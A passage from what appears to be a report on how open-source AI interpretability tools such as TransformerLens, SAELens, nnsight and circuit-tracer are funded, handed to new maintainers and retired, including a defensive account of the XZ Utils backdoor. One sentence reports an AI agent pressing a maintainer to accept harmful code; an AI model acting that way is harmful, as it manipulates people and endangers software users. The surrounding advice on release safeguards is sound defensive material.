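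The same list shows that little of Nanda's budget goes to software. By about mid-2026, he had given away roughly $587,000 through Manifund, of which TransformerLens and Decode received $19,800, or about 3%. His largest donation was $200,000 to Forethought, a research organisation that studies the wider effects of AI. Most of the rest went to research, forecasting and public education. Software maintainers therefore can't treat his budget as regular income.

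He doesn't fully control the size of that budget either. Manifund's two largest deposits were $250,000 each, followed by deposits of $100,000, $25,000 and about $2,000. Other donors added $29,000 in 2026. He had about $69,000 left, which would have covered Lin's 2024 budget for a little over three months.

TransformerLens is more exposed to this risk than Decode. Since Meyer took over the library, its only publicly known funders have been Nanda, who gave a $13,000 grant, and Chen, who made a small donation. Decode has received money from the LTFF, Tallinn and Nanda. Tallinn's grant is by far the largest whose amount is known, so Decode may depend more on him than on Nanda.

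### Who pays in 2026

It isn't clear who funds either project now. While version 3 of TransformerLens was still in beta, Meyer wrote on Manifund that full-time development had funding "through the end of the year", but he didn't name the funder. The comment has no exact date, so he could have meant the end of 2025, shortly before Jonah Larson became the primary maintainer in February 2026, or the end of 2026. Nanda's $13,000 was for only two months, so most of the money must have come from elsewhere.

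Decode's funding is harder to work out. When Lin closed his Manifund page in about 2025, he thanked his first donors and mentioned "current and new" ones, again without naming them. The 2024 grant of $133,000 would have paid for about six months at the rate in his original budget. Decode isn't on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list, but the list leaves out some of that year's awards, and Decode may not have applied. Nanda's payments up to mid-2026 don't include a second grant to Decode or TransformerLens.

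Neuronpedia was still running at the end of August 2026, when Lin announced its new engine, so something was covering its server costs, whether grants, donated computing or Lin's own money. Users who rely on the site, or on TransformerLens, should ask the maintainer who pays for the work and when the current funding ends, because they would learn more about the next year from that than from a list of past grants.

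## Relying on government, university and company support

The maintainers of nnsight, who work for the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) at Northeastern University, have a more predictable income than those of TransformerLens or Neuronpedia. In 2024 the US National Science Foundation announced a $9 million grant for NDIF. Spread over four years, that is about $2.25 million a year, or nine times what Lin requested to run Neuronpedia in 2024.

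### The federal award

According to *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, an entry in HigherGov's database of federal spending, the award runs from 1 May 2024 to 30 April 2028. NSF first obligated (legally committed) $1,609,400 and had raised this to $6,191,643 by 12 August 2025, leaving about $2.8 million of the announced sum not yet obligated.

If NSF never committed the rest of the award and NDIF spent its money at an even rate, $6.19 million would last until about the end of January 2027, 15 months before the award is due to end. NSF may well have added more since August 2025. The current figure is in NSF's public award database under award number 2408455.

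The award is a cooperative agreement, which US law tells federal agencies to use instead of an ordinary grant when they expect to be substantially involved in the work. Agency staff may review plans, agree milestones and approve major changes. NSF also tends to release money for long awards in stages, and later stages usually depend on good progress and on Congress providing the funds. NDIF's leaders therefore probably have less freedom to change direction than a maintainer with a small grant from Manifund.

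The $9 million covers much more than nnsight. According to HigherGov, it funds a shared computing service that hosts the largest open models, an open-source library, and a national training programme with online modules, course materials and workshops. NDIF is developing the training with a network of 63 universities and colleges. The public record doesn't show how the money is divided among these parts, so the cost of maintaining nnsight alone is unknown.

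The award also doesn't cover the full cost of the service. Much of the computing comes from DeltaAI, a GPU cluster at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois. According to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*, DeltaAI is one of a group of computing systems that NSF funds for researchers across the country. HigherGov's entry for NDIF shows no planned subawards (parts of an award that the recipient passes on to other organisations), which suggests that Northeastern isn't paying NCSA out of the $9 million. NSF pays for the cluster separately, and NCSA's *NSF Awards Additional $9.8 Million for Delta, DeltaAI* describes one such payment for DeltaAI and its sister system. If NCSA lost this funding or needed the GPUs for other users, NDIF would have to find computing elsewhere, even if it still had money left in its own award.

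### Paying for a team of engineers

In March 2026, NDIF listed nine people on its website. Five were the researchers responsible for the award, led by David Bau. The other four were a principal software engineer (Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman), two research software engineers (Michael Ripa and Adam Belfki) and an outreach manager (Emma Bortz). In 2025, NDIF had an 11-member advisory board, which included an assistant director of NCSA.

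A team like this would be hard to build on two-month grants. A new engineer may need months to learn the code, and few people will leave a permanent job for such a short contract. A four-year award lets a university offer a salary and benefits for long enough to make the move worthwhile. Several engineers can also review each other's changes and cover for each other during holidays. An outreach manager can take on some of the teaching and user support that a lone maintainer has to do alongside working on the code.

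Engineers probably account for a fairly small part of the award. NDIF doesn't publish its salaries, but assuming each engineer costs Northeastern $200,000 a year, including benefits and overheads, three would cost $600,000, or about 27% of the average annual budget. Having three engineers also doesn't guarantee a truck factor of three, since one of them may still write most of the code that the rest depends on.

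### What happens after April 2028

It's unclear how NDIF will pay for its service after the award ends. The service is free, so it has no income from users to replace the federal money. Without a new funder, Northeastern would have to move the engineers to other projects or let them go. The service might keep running for a while, but nobody would add new models or repair the server when the software it depends on changed.

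nnsight would still run small models locally, and because NDIF publishes its server code under the MIT licence, another university could run a copy of the service. The main obstacle is the hardware. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, needs about 140 gigabytes of GPU memory for its weights alone. A well-funded laboratory could do this for its own researchers, but a free service for the whole country would also need spare capacity, user accounts and someone to fix it when it broke.

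NSF has given other projects money to continue. In 2026, it announced funding to turn the National Science Data Fabric from a pilot into a national service. That project is unrelated to NDIF, despite the similar name. NSF also has a programme for building communities around open-source software, Pathways to Enable Open-Source Ecosystems. One of the programme's awards provides $1.5 million for generative AI software from September 2025 to August 2027. An award of that size might support nnsight and its users, but at $750,000 a year it would replace only a third of NDIF's present budget.

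Grant renewal isn't certain even for widely used research software. Neuroscientists faced this uncertainty when the main grant for Neurodata Without Borders, a shared data standard, approached its end in March 2026, according to The Transmitter's *Neurophysiology data-sharing system faces funding cliff*. Government priorities can also change during an award. In NSF's original announcement, its programme director for NDIF linked the project to the White House executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. HigherGov still listed NDIF's award as ongoing in August 2025, but a new application would have to fit the government's priorities in 2027 or 2028.

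NSF usually takes about six months to decide on a proposal, so NDIF would also need to apply by about autumn 2027 to avoid a funding gap. Researchers planning work that runs past April 2028 can reduce their risk by checking that their main experiments also run on a smaller model they can host themselves.

### What universities provide

Universities provide much of the organisation that independent maintainers lack. Northeastern can receive federal money, employ people and sign contracts, so NDIF doesn't need a fiscal sponsor. The university can also reach users through teaching. According to Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI*, students and researchers from across the country can attend NDIF workshops, and attendees are meant to help colleagues at their own institutions.

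Universities add a charge for buildings and administration to most federal awards, often around half of the direct costs of the research. At a rate of exactly 50%, a $9 million award would leave $6 million for the project. The actual figure for NDIF could be higher or lower, because rates differ between universities and some costs, such as equipment, are usually exempt. Either way, the charge is much larger than the 8% fee in the earlier fiscal sponsor example.

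Students are a less dependable source of maintenance. A student typically writes a tool because she needs it for her own experiment, and publishes the code with the paper. A doctorate in the United States often takes five or six years, so if the tool comes out in her third year, she may have only two or three years left to maintain it while also writing other papers and looking for a job. Other laboratories may start to depend on the tool just as she leaves, and her new employer may not let her work on it.

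A student maintainer's professor may understand the method well but have never worked on the code. The next student could learn the code, but has to do original research to graduate. The best time for a hand-off is therefore while the first student is still in the laboratory and can review the new maintainer's changes.

NDIF avoids much of this problem by employing engineers, whose jobs don't end with a degree. Their jobs may still depend on the award. When a federal award ends, a project could lose several engineers in the same month, whereas students usually leave one at a time.

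### What companies provide

AI companies mostly contribute finished code, trained weights and their employees' time. The May 2025 launch of circuit-tracer, a library that produces graphs using Anthropic's method, involved all three. According to Anthropic, its fellows and researchers supplied the code, the non-profit Decode Research connected the library to its Neuronpedia website, and the graphs for Google's Gemma 2 model used transcoder weights from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope project.

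Employees' time can be as valuable as the code. In August 2025, Lin wrote in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* that Anthropic had spent significant time helping other groups, including his own, understand and implement its method properly. Lin has a reason to praise Anthropic because his organisation benefits from working with it, but he also described what the cooperation had produced.

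Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the interpretability company Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode wrote a joint study of circuit tracing. For one part, four teams divided up the work of developing, training and testing 11 transcoder designs on several models, which saved each group from repeating the others' experiments. The same work led to version 0.2.0 of circuit-tracer, which used less memory and supported cross-layer transcoders, whose features can affect several later layers. EleutherAI also released a library for training these transcoders with limited GPU power.

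However, companies can choose what to release, which affects what outside researchers study. Neuronpedia could add graphs for the Qwen3 4B model in August 2025 because the Anthropic Fellows had trained transcoders for that model. Someone else would have had to provide the GPUs and expertise to train a set for a different model.

### Who runs the software after a company releases it

Companies often leave the hosting of their interpretability tools to someone else. In May 2026, Anthropic released natural language autoencoders (NLAs), pairs of models in which one translates activations into English and the other translates the English back, so that researchers can measure how much information the text has kept. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) describes how Anthropic and Decode divided the work. Anthropic supplied the library for training NLAs and two trained pairs, one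 for Gemma 3 27B and one for Llama 3.3 70B. Neuronpedia runs the website and an API that lets other programs use the NLAs.

Neuronpedia limits each user to 120 requests an hour, each covering up to 16 tokens, to leave enough capacity for everyone. Researchers who need more have to email the team. Lin and Chanin don't say who pays for the servers. Anthropic may be contributing, but Decode clearly runs the service day to day and answers its users.

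That work can grow after the release. Lin and Chanin invited researchers to train NLAs for other models and submit them to Neuronpedia. They also announced eight new groups of SAEs. Three came from Qwen Scope, for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models, and the others came from individual researchers. Chanin helped make the SAEs work with SAELens. Each addition helps researchers, but it also gives Decode more data to store and more names and settings to keep compatible with future software.

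A company pays mostly once to publish a set of weights, but the host pays for as long as people use them. Before agreeing to host a tool, a maintainer should ask the company behind it to pay for the servers for a fixed period and to name an employee who will answer technical questions. It also helps to agree in advance when the host can take the tool down. Otherwise, the host may have to choose between paying the bills itself and disappointing users who expect the tool to stay online.

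### The money available to a commercial company

Investors have put far more money into Goodfire, which sells interpretability technology, than any known funder has given to the free tools. Goodfire announced a first funding round of $7 million in 2024. According to its own announcements, it then raised $50 million in April 2025 from investors including Anthropic (*Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*) and another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion (*Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*).

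| Source of money | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfire's three announced rounds | $207 million | Research, products and company growth |
| NSF award to NDIF | $9 million over four years | nnsight, a computing service and training |
| Known philanthropic grants for software and general support | $230,300 over about three years | TransformerLens, Neuronpedia and SAELens |

Goodfire's total is 23 times NDIF's award and about 900 times the known philanthropic grants. These sums aren't directly comparable, because investors expect a return and Goodfire has to pay for a large research team as well as software. Even so, grants missing from the philanthropic total can't explain a gap this large. Tom McGrath, who received the $4,000 Manifund grant for open SAEs in 2024, is now Goodfire's chief scientist.

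Little of Goodfire's money is likely to reach the free libraries. The company uses its main platform for its own research and with selected customers, and it has withdrawn its earlier public demo and API. It does contribute to open work, including the joint study of circuit tracing. Goodfire is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit, but this doesn't oblige the company to maintain software for researchers who don't pay.

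A company like Goodfire can also compete with free projects for engineers. It can offer a salary and shares, whereas Meyer asked for $5,000 a month to work on TransformerLens. But a company that uses an open library has a reason to fix the bugs that affect its own work, and can share those fixes with little extra work.

### How the three kinds of support differ

| | Government | Universities | Companies |
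|---|---|---|---|
| Length of commitment | Four years for NDIF, to April 2028 | Long for permanent professors; a few years for students and staff on grants | Often no stated commitment after release |
| Freedom to set priorities | The team proposes the work, but NSF has to agree to major changes | Professors choose their own research, but students need results they can publish | Employees usually work on what their company considers useful |
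| What ends the support | The award expires, or the agency stops adding money | A student graduates, a professor moves or a grant runs out | The company changes its strategy or moves staff to other work |

Government and university support overlap, because federal awards pay for many university jobs. The National Science Foundation (NSF) could be paying for most of the support a project gets from a federal award, a host university and time on a national computing cluster, even though these look like three independent sources. Company support depends less on NSF's budget, but it can end with much less notice.

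For a library, the most useful company support may be an employee who is allowed to keep reviewing changes. A hosted platform also needs money for GPUs. Maintainers should ask supporters for a specific number of hours of review or months of computing, and record when each commitment ends.

### Whether AI Forge can pay for upkeep

AI Forge, a new federal programme, will fund research on interpretability, keeping AI systems under control and protecting them from attack, but it isn't designed for maintaining software. NSF and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, announced it in June 2026. *Department of War Executes White House Strategy*, a government press release reprinted in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer, puts AI Forge at $40 million but doesn't specify how many years that covers.

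DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, describes planned projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more that last up to a year. At those sizes, $40 million would fund between 13 and 53 projects if none of it were spent on administration. A single award could exceed a year of NDIF's funding, but the team receiving it would have to find new money within 12 months.

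Some of the conditions would suit open-source developers. DARPA wants participants to share what they produce, preferably under a permissive licence such as MIT's. The programme also aims to give university researchers access to very large models and the computing to run them (DARPA, 2026). Researchers studying these models would probably need tools like nnsight, so a project could reasonably include the cost of adapting those tools.

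Other conditions make routine maintenance a poor fit. DARPA describes the projects as high-risk, high-reward fundamental research and doesn't mention software upkeep in its request. Projects must address one of 15 challenges, which the organisers will review every six months. A maintainer who proposed to spend a year answering users' questions and fixing old functions would struggle to compete with a team promising a new method.

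Universities must lead the projects, and DARPA expects to limit key positions to US citizens and permanent residents. NDIF could apply through Northeastern. Decode and TransformerLens would probably need a university to include them as partners, and it isn't clear whether the rules will allow this. If they do, a university team that used SAELens, for example, could budget for some of Chanin's time, but only for work its research project needed.

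The programme's progress was also unclear in autumn 2026. NSF had said that a non-profit would run it through a forum of universities, companies and government agencies, starting in the summer. On 24 October, DARPA's *AI Forge* still described the forum as planned, although nearly 130 responses had arrived from universities. GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*, an undated company web page, describes the first funding cycle as closed and says a schedule for the next will follow. Before spending weeks on a proposal, a maintainer may want to ask DARPA who is running the competition and whether a budget can include software maintenance.

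## Handing a project to a new maintainer

Funding keeps maintainers working, but most eventually leave. The project then needs a hand-off, in which a new primary maintainer takes over. TransformerLens has had two hand-offs since the start of 2024. SAELens has passed from its author to another researcher, and circuit-tracer has moved to a new organisation but kept its main developer.

| Project | Change | Date | Reason | Repository's account |
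|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Neel Nanda to Joseph Bloom and one other maintainer | Probably before April 2024 | Not established | `TransformerLensOrg` |
| TransformerLens | Joseph Bloom to Bryce Meyer | April 2024 | Not established | `TransformerLensOrg` |
| TransformerLens | Bryce Meyer to Jonah Larson | February 2026 | Meyer needed to step back | `TransformerLensOrg` |
| SAELens | Joseph Bloom to David Chanin | Shared by September 2024; Chanin the only active developer named in January 2026 | Not stated; Bloom took a job at the UK AI Security Institute | `decoderesearch` |
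| circuit-tracer | Anthropic to Decode Research, with Michael Hanna still developing it | February 2026 | Not stated | `decoderesearch` |

### The steps of a hand-off

A hand-off is easiest when the maintainer finds a successor before leaving and the two work side by side for a while. The maintainer passes on knowledge, then access, and then announces the change. The successor then clears the backlog. The TransformerLens hand-off followed this order only in part, and the deviations caused some visible problems.

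Maintainers can best find a successor while they are still active, because they can see whose contributions are good. In a 2019 study of abandoned projects, Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues found that about half of the projects that recovered did so entirely through people who had contributed before the maintainers left.

TransformerLens's new maintainers came to the project through people they knew. In an undated Manifund profile, Bloom described himself as one of the library's two current maintainers. At the end of March 2024, he asked Meyer during a chat whether Meyer might like to become the primary maintainer. Meyer started part-time at the beginning of April. Meyer doesn't explain why Bloom was looking for someone, but Bloom was also running SAELens.

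Meyer therefore had only a few days between the offer and the job, and he had to work out some of the library's history himself. While updating old demonstrations, he found a handful of places where earlier developers had broken compatibility. Those developers might have been able to list their changes in an afternoon, but Meyer wrote that he didn't know the full extent of the changes and that tracing them all was probably not worth the time. He raised the version number to 2.0 and started afresh.

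The next hand-off was much more gradual. Larson, a former colleague of Meyer's, followed his work on version 3.0 from summer 2025, began contributing that autumn and became primary maintainer in February 2026. Meyer still helped him finish the release, which came out on 17 April, and Larson called him "an invaluable resource".

This period of shared work is a good time to test the instructions. The newcomer can prepare a release from the written steps while the outgoing maintainer watches and fills in whatever is missing. They can also answer users' questions together, which shows the newcomer which parts of the library confuse people.

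A maintainer should pass on knowledge, which takes months, before an owner grants access, which takes a few minutes. A successor needs to know why the code is designed as it is, what its known faults are, who relies on unusual features and what users have been promised. Meyer had written much of this down. In his announcement of version 2.0, he explained the versioning rule, listed the features due for removal and set out plans for the next month, three months and year. Two years later, Larson still followed the rule and organized his own plans by the same three periods.

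A handover usually includes access to the GitHub organisation, the package's name on PyPI, the documentation site, the chat workspace and any passwords that automated scripts use. If the repository is on a personal account, it has to move too, and the maintainers then need to update the PyPI settings for which repository may publish the package. The old maintainer can keep access until an agreed date in case something goes wrong.

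An announcement of the handover should name the new maintainer, give the date of the change and explain what the old maintainer will still do. *Passing the torch*, a post on the forum of Open Robotics, which develops free software for robots, is a good model. In it, a departing infrastructure leader listed the roles they were giving up, said they needed to recharge after more than eight years, and named a successor who had been part of the project since its early days.

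Larson introduced himself in the announcement of version 3.0, about two months after he took over. The delay probably did little harm, since regular contributors would have seen his name on the work, but it left other users with outdated information about whom to contact. Announcing hand-offs also matters for security, because without an announcement users have no easy way to tell a legitimate new maintainer from someone who has taken over an account.

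The successor takes on the backlog last because judging it requires some knowledge of the code. Meyer moved much faster than this. In his first month, he and the contributors merged about 30 proposals from around 20 people. Some added support for new models such as Mixtral and Llama 3.

One of those merges added `HookedSAETransformer`, a component for inserting SAEs into a model. Meyer removed it "at the last minute" before version 2.0, when the project moved that work to SAELens. The code was kept in SAELens, but anyone already using it in TransformerLens had to switch libraries. A new maintainer can avoid this by replying to everyone in the first few weeks and merging only fixes, leaving new features until the project's direction is clear.

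Larson gave priority to the release, which was reasonable because it had been in preparation for more than a year, but this left some contributors waiting. He merged contributions during his first two months. Some proposals were still open in April, and he made dealing with them his main goal for the following month.

### Recruiting software engineers

Meyer and Larson are professional software engineers who connected with the project through personal contacts. Meyer had almost 15 years of experience, from embedded software to API design, but had been closely involved in AI safety for only about nine months.

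Meyer introduced standard development practices that the library had lacked. Contributors used to put all their changes into the main copy of the code, and a script built the documentation from that copy, so the documentation often described functions that users couldn't install yet. Meyer created a separate copy for development and changed the main one only for releases. He also began publishing a report showing which parts of the code had no tests, so volunteers could see where to start.

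Meyer's disadvantage was his lack of research experience. He wrote that he would need to talk to users a lot to be sure the library met their needs, some of which a researcher would have known from their own experiments. He also thought that being an outsider gave him a different perspective from the people who had built the tool. He was introducing himself to users, so he had a reason to present his background favourably.

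Later comments from users suggest that Meyer learned the library well. On Meyer's 2025 Manifund fundraising page, Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali credited him with an expert understanding of the library's features and with answering questions on Slack. Ali was recommending that people donate, so his review isn't neutral. Still, Meyer designed most of the system that became version 3.0, which would have been difficult without a good grasp of how researchers used the old one.

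An engineer could probably take over TransformerLens more easily than some other interpretability tools. They can test much of the work by checking whether the library's results match those from Hugging Face's version of the same model. Moving the SAE code to SAELens also left fewer research questions for the maintainer to settle.

Recruiting through friends is quick, and at least one maintainer can vouch for the recruit's identity and past work. It also leaves out good candidates whom nobody on the project knows. Neither Meyer nor Larson mentions an open search. If Meyer hadn't had a suitable former colleague in 2025, the library might have had no primary maintainer halfway through its largest redesign. A short notice in the README saying that the project wants a second maintainer would cost nothing and could run alongside private enquiries.

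### SAELens and the loss of research expertise

Bloom wrote SAELens and later shared its maintenance with Chanin. A September 2024 copy of the package's description lists them as joint maintainers. Bloom co-founded Decode Research, which now owns the repository, before joining the UK AI Security Institute. He is the institute's head of model transparency, according to *Joseph Bloom*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

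Chanin and Bloom had already co-written *A is for Absorption*, a paper about a fault in which an SAE's feature for a general idea fails to respond in some cases because a more specific feature responds instead. Chanin was therefore a contributor who knew the science as well as the code. He and Bloom maintained the library jointly for some time before Chanin became its only publicly named active developer.

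The end of this hand-off is hard to date because the project never clearly announced it. A December 2025 copy of the SAELens README still listed Bloom and three others as maintainers. A month later, Chanin and colleagues credited the project's active development to Chanin alone.

Curt Tigges, Decode's science lead, probably left after 29 May 2025, when Anthropic still gave him that title. Decode lost most of its research expertise when he left. Nanda funded Chanin's request partly to make up for this loss, and wrote on Manifund that he had really liked Chanin's work on feature absorption.

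Maintaining SAELens takes more research judgement than maintaining TransformerLens. If a programmer misreads a paper about a new kind of SAE, the resulting code may still train one that looks plausible, and there is often no standard version to compare it with. Chanin seems to have supplied that judgement. By January 2026 SAELens had several newer designs, including matching pursuit SAEs, which pick features one at a time, choosing whichever best matches what the earlier ones haven't explained. He has since added a benchmark with known answers, which should make such mistakes easier for his successor to find.

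SAELens now relies on Chanin for both research and programming. If he left, Decode would have to replace both kinds of expertise at once. It would also need to check who controls the package's name on PyPI. The account that can publish SAELens may still be Bloom's, in which case the hand-off isn't finished.

### circuit-tracer and the end of a fellowship

Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote circuit-tracer during fellowships at Anthropic. A fellow usually stops working on a project when the fellowship ends, so the organisation running the programme needs to decide early who will answer questions afterwards. Anthropic didn't name a long-term maintainer when it released the library in May 2025.

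The library avoided the usual problem because Hanna kept developing it. According to an update by Lin and colleagues, he was still its main named developer in April 2026. The update doesn't mention Piotrowski. Hanna is a researcher at the University of Amsterdam and uses this kind of method in his own work, so he has a reason to continue that doesn't depend on Anthropic.

The circuit-tracer project announced in its release notes on 23 February 2026 that it was officially part of Decode Research. Its repository has moved from its original account, `safety-research`, to Decode's. The notes give no reason for the change, but Decode had an obvious interest in the library, since Neuronpedia used it to draw graphs and Lin had handled its connection to the site from the start. The notes also credit Lin with making the package's internal version number match the release number, a small fix that helps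 users report which version they have.

After the move, one volunteer wrote the main new feature of version 0.4.0, which lets researchers trace the causes of a wider range of outputs, and two more helped with version 0.5.0 in April. Any of the three might become a second maintainer. Tests that Hanna and his colleagues added in January would also help a newcomer by checking that the library gives identical results whether it runs a model through TransformerLens or nnsight.

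The move left one question open. circuit-tracer's page on PyPI shows that a GitHub account called `Caerii` published version 0.5.0 there, not Decode's account. PyPI's record also names a different commit from the one that Decode marked as version 0.5.0, so the two packages may not contain the same code. The account may belong to a contributor who publishes the package with Hanna's agreement, and nothing on the page suggests that it is harmful. Users who want Decode's own version can install it from the repository:

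```
pip install git+https://github.com/decoderesearch/circuit-tracer@v0.5.0
```

Decode could settle the matter by stating in the README who publishes the package, or by taking over its name on PyPI.

### The risk of giving a newcomer publishing rights

Anyone who can publish a new version of a library can run code on the computers of everyone who installs it. Interpretability researchers often work on shared GPU clusters, and some have access to models that aren't public. According to TransformerLens, its users must also store a Hugging Face access token where the program can read it if they want restricted models such as Llama. A harmful release of TransformerLens could copy that token without disturbing the experiment. It would also reach SAELens users, because installing SAELens installs TransformerLens.

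The best-known case of a newcomer abusing this trust involved XZ Utils, a set of free file-compression tools that most Linux systems include. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years without pay. Somebody using the name Jia Tan sent a first contribution in late 2021 and then did a lot of useful work. In 2022, several accounts that nobody has linked to real people complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and urged Collin to bring in another maintainer. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that the project was an unpaid hobby. By 2023, Jia Tan was publishing releases.

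Two versions that Jia Tan published in February and March 2024 contained a backdoor. On some Linux systems, it would have let whoever held a secret key run commands through SSH, the standard program for logging in to a computer remotely. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found it largely by luck, after noticing that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual, and made it public on 29 March. The damage was small because the harmful versions had mostly reached only test editions of Linux by then.

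Much of Jia Tan's approach looked like a normal hand-off. A tired maintainer found an active contributor, worked alongside that person and gradually shared access. Most projects also get complaints like these, and TransformerLens had plenty of neglected proposals when Meyer arrived. But as far as anyone knows, no one on the xz project had met Jia Tan, whereas Meyer had worked with Larson.

Attackers can now automate this kind of pressure. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had pressed an open-source maintainer to accept harmful code. Maintainers can protect themselves by refusing to decide about access during an argument. They can point to written rules for becoming a maintainer and ask someone outside the discussion for an opinion. A genuine volunteer may find the wait annoying but can keep contributing in the meantime.

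### Safeguards that a small project can manage

A library with one or two part-time maintainers can't run background checks, and elaborate rules might drive away the help it needs. It can still increase a newcomer's access in stages. GitHub has a role called "triage" that lets people sort and close issues without changing any code. On PyPI, a "maintainer" can upload new versions, while an "owner" can also add or remove people and delete the project. A cautious schedule might look like this:

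| Stage | Access | When to grant it |
|---|---|---|
| New helper | Sort issues and propose changes | After a few useful contributions |
| Reviewer | Merge changes that a second person has approved | After about three months and a video call |
| Release manager | Start a release that a second person has to approve | After about six months and one supervised release |
| Owner | Control the accounts and package name | After the public announcement of the hand-off |

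The times are only a guide. A former colleague could reasonably move faster, as Larson did, while an anonymous contributor might stay at the second stage for a year or more. A video call does little to confirm someone's identity now that AI can imitate faces and voices, so a reference from a colleague or university is better evidence.

The most useful rule is that nobody can change the code and publish it alone. GitHub can require another person's approval before a change enters the main copy. It can do the same for releases if the publishing script contains these lines:

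```yaml
jobs:
  publish:
    environment: release
```

In the repository's settings, the owners then choose who can approve jobs that use `release`, prevent people from approving their own, and add a delay of up to 30 days. A delay of a day or two gives others time to object. The approver should be able to waive it for an urgent fix, since leaving a serious bug unfixed can do more harm than the small risk of an attack.

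TransformerLens lists two maintainers, so it could use these rules now if Meyer still has time to look at releases. A project with one maintainer can't, because it has no second person to approve each change. Its maintainer could instead ask the maintainer of a library that depends on the project to approve only releases. Chanin, for example, has a good reason to check what goes into TransformerLens, because his own users install it.

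Reviewers also need to know that the published files match the code they read. In the XZ case, part of the backdoor was in the public repository, disguised as test data, but the script that activated it appeared only in the release files that Jia Tan prepared. An automated script that builds each release from the repository makes it much harder to add code only to the release files, and PyPI can record which repository and commit the files came from. Users can see from that record that an unfamiliar account published circuit-tracer. Test data still needs careful review, especially saved models in older PyTorch formats, which can run code when a program loads them.

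Jia Tan spent more than two years earning Collin's trust, so a six-month waiting period would not have stopped someone that patient. It would stop attempts that involve less time and effort, which are probably more common. A small library is also a less attractive target than software on almost every Linux machine, although its users include organisations that test and study the most advanced AI models. For most interpretability projects, the larger danger is still that a maintainer leaves and nobody takes over, so safeguards should delay the granting of release rights without delaying the search for a successor.

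## Withdrawing, archiving or replacing a tool

When a project finds no new maintainer or no longer needs one, its current maintainer has to decide whether to end it and how much work to put into ending it well.

### When ending a project is right

A maintainer has good reason to retire a tool when researchers have given up its method, another tool does the same job, or nobody is willing to look after the code. *Discontinuing a Research Software Project*, an article on the scientific software website BSSw, adds that many research projects have an end date from the start because their funding lasts only three to five years. The Software Sustainability Institute's *Your project ending don't panic* gives two examples of software that was never worth sustaining: a program that others could easily rewrite from a published algorithm, and one that was mainly a training exercise.

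A project with little recent activity has not necessarily been abandoned. A small mathematical library may need no changes for years, though interpretability libraries are rarely that stable because they depend on PyTorch and Transformers, which keep changing. The *Practitioner Guide* from CHAOSS, a group that develops measures of open-source health, recommends checking proposed changes, new issues, downloads and any forks that people still update. CHAOSS also advises maintainers to consult existing contributors before deciding a project's future, since one of them may want to continue it.

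If a maintainer stops work on a library and doesn't announce it, new users may build on it without realising that nobody will fix its bugs. A clear notice prevents this and takes a few minutes to write.

### The steps of an orderly end

Notice that a tool is being retired belongs at the top of the README, in the documentation, in the project's chat and on its PyPI page. CHAOSS suggests giving users of an active project about six months to move. In GitHub's *Dos and don'ts when sunsetting open source projects*, a developer named Terpstra recommends at least a month. Six months suits research software better, because reviewers may ask for new experiments long after a researcher submits a paper. Notice matters even more for a hosted platform, whose users need time to export their data before the servers shut down.

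The notice should name a replacement if there is one. When the computational biologist Olga Botvinnik retired her plotting library, she directed its users to another, Seaborn. BSSw also recommends explaining how to convert saved data to another format. For a library that trains SAEs, this could be a short script that converts saved SAEs into files SAELens can load.

The maintainer then publishes a last working release and records the exact version of every package it ran with. In a clean installation where all the tests pass, this command makes the list:

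```
pip freeze > requirements-final.txt
```

The list of exact dependency versions should be a separate file, because a library that required those versions would conflict with other packages on many users' machines. The last release can still set a maximum version for its main dependencies, since nobody will test it with later ones. The maintainer should also write down the Python version, the GPU driver and the exact revision of any model weights, which `pip freeze` doesn't record.

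To retire a tool, the owner archives its repository on GitHub, which makes it read-only. People can still download or fork the code but can't open issues or propose changes. The owner can reverse this later. A copy in Software Heritage, a public archive of source code, keeps the code available if the GitHub account is lost. Archiving the repository doesn't save files that the code downloads from elsewhere. A service such as Zenodo can store data and weights and give them a permanent identifier for papers to cite.

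Advice differs on how much tidying to do. CHAOSS recommends reviewing every open issue and proposal, whereas Third Bit's *Deliberate Closure* recommends skipping bug triage, new tests and tutorials. A lone maintainer with little time left should probably follow Third Bit's advice, but still list any known faults that produce wrong numbers. BSSw suggests using a file called `final-status.txt` to record the design decisions and findings that never appeared in a paper.

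Somebody has to keep the project's web address working. According to BSSw, expired domain names are a common reason researchers lose track of finished projects. A single page on free hosting is enough to direct visitors to the archived code and data.

### How five endings worked out

| Tool | What ended | Date | Replacement | What users could still recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucid | Development | Last change 6 February 2023; archived by 16 January 2025 | None named in the README | All the code, but its Colab notebooks no longer run as written |
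| TransformerLens | The SAE class | Spring 2024 | SAELens | The class in SAELens and a copy of the last 1.x release |
| Neuronpedia | The neuron-explaining game | Early 2024 | A research platform on the same site | Not established |
| Goodfire | Public SAE demo and API | By February 2026 | None named in the notice | The published method and anything users had saved |
| Theano | Major development by its laboratory | November 2017 | None officially; users later made forks | All the code |

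Google released Lucid in 2018 alongside Google Research's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, a paper on understanding image models. Researchers could run its notebooks in Colab, Google's online service for running code, without installing anything. But Lucid needed version 1 of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, and its developers never moved it to version 2. According to its README, volunteers maintained Lucid and couldn't offer much technical support. The README included a one-line setting that switched Colab back to TensorFlow 1.

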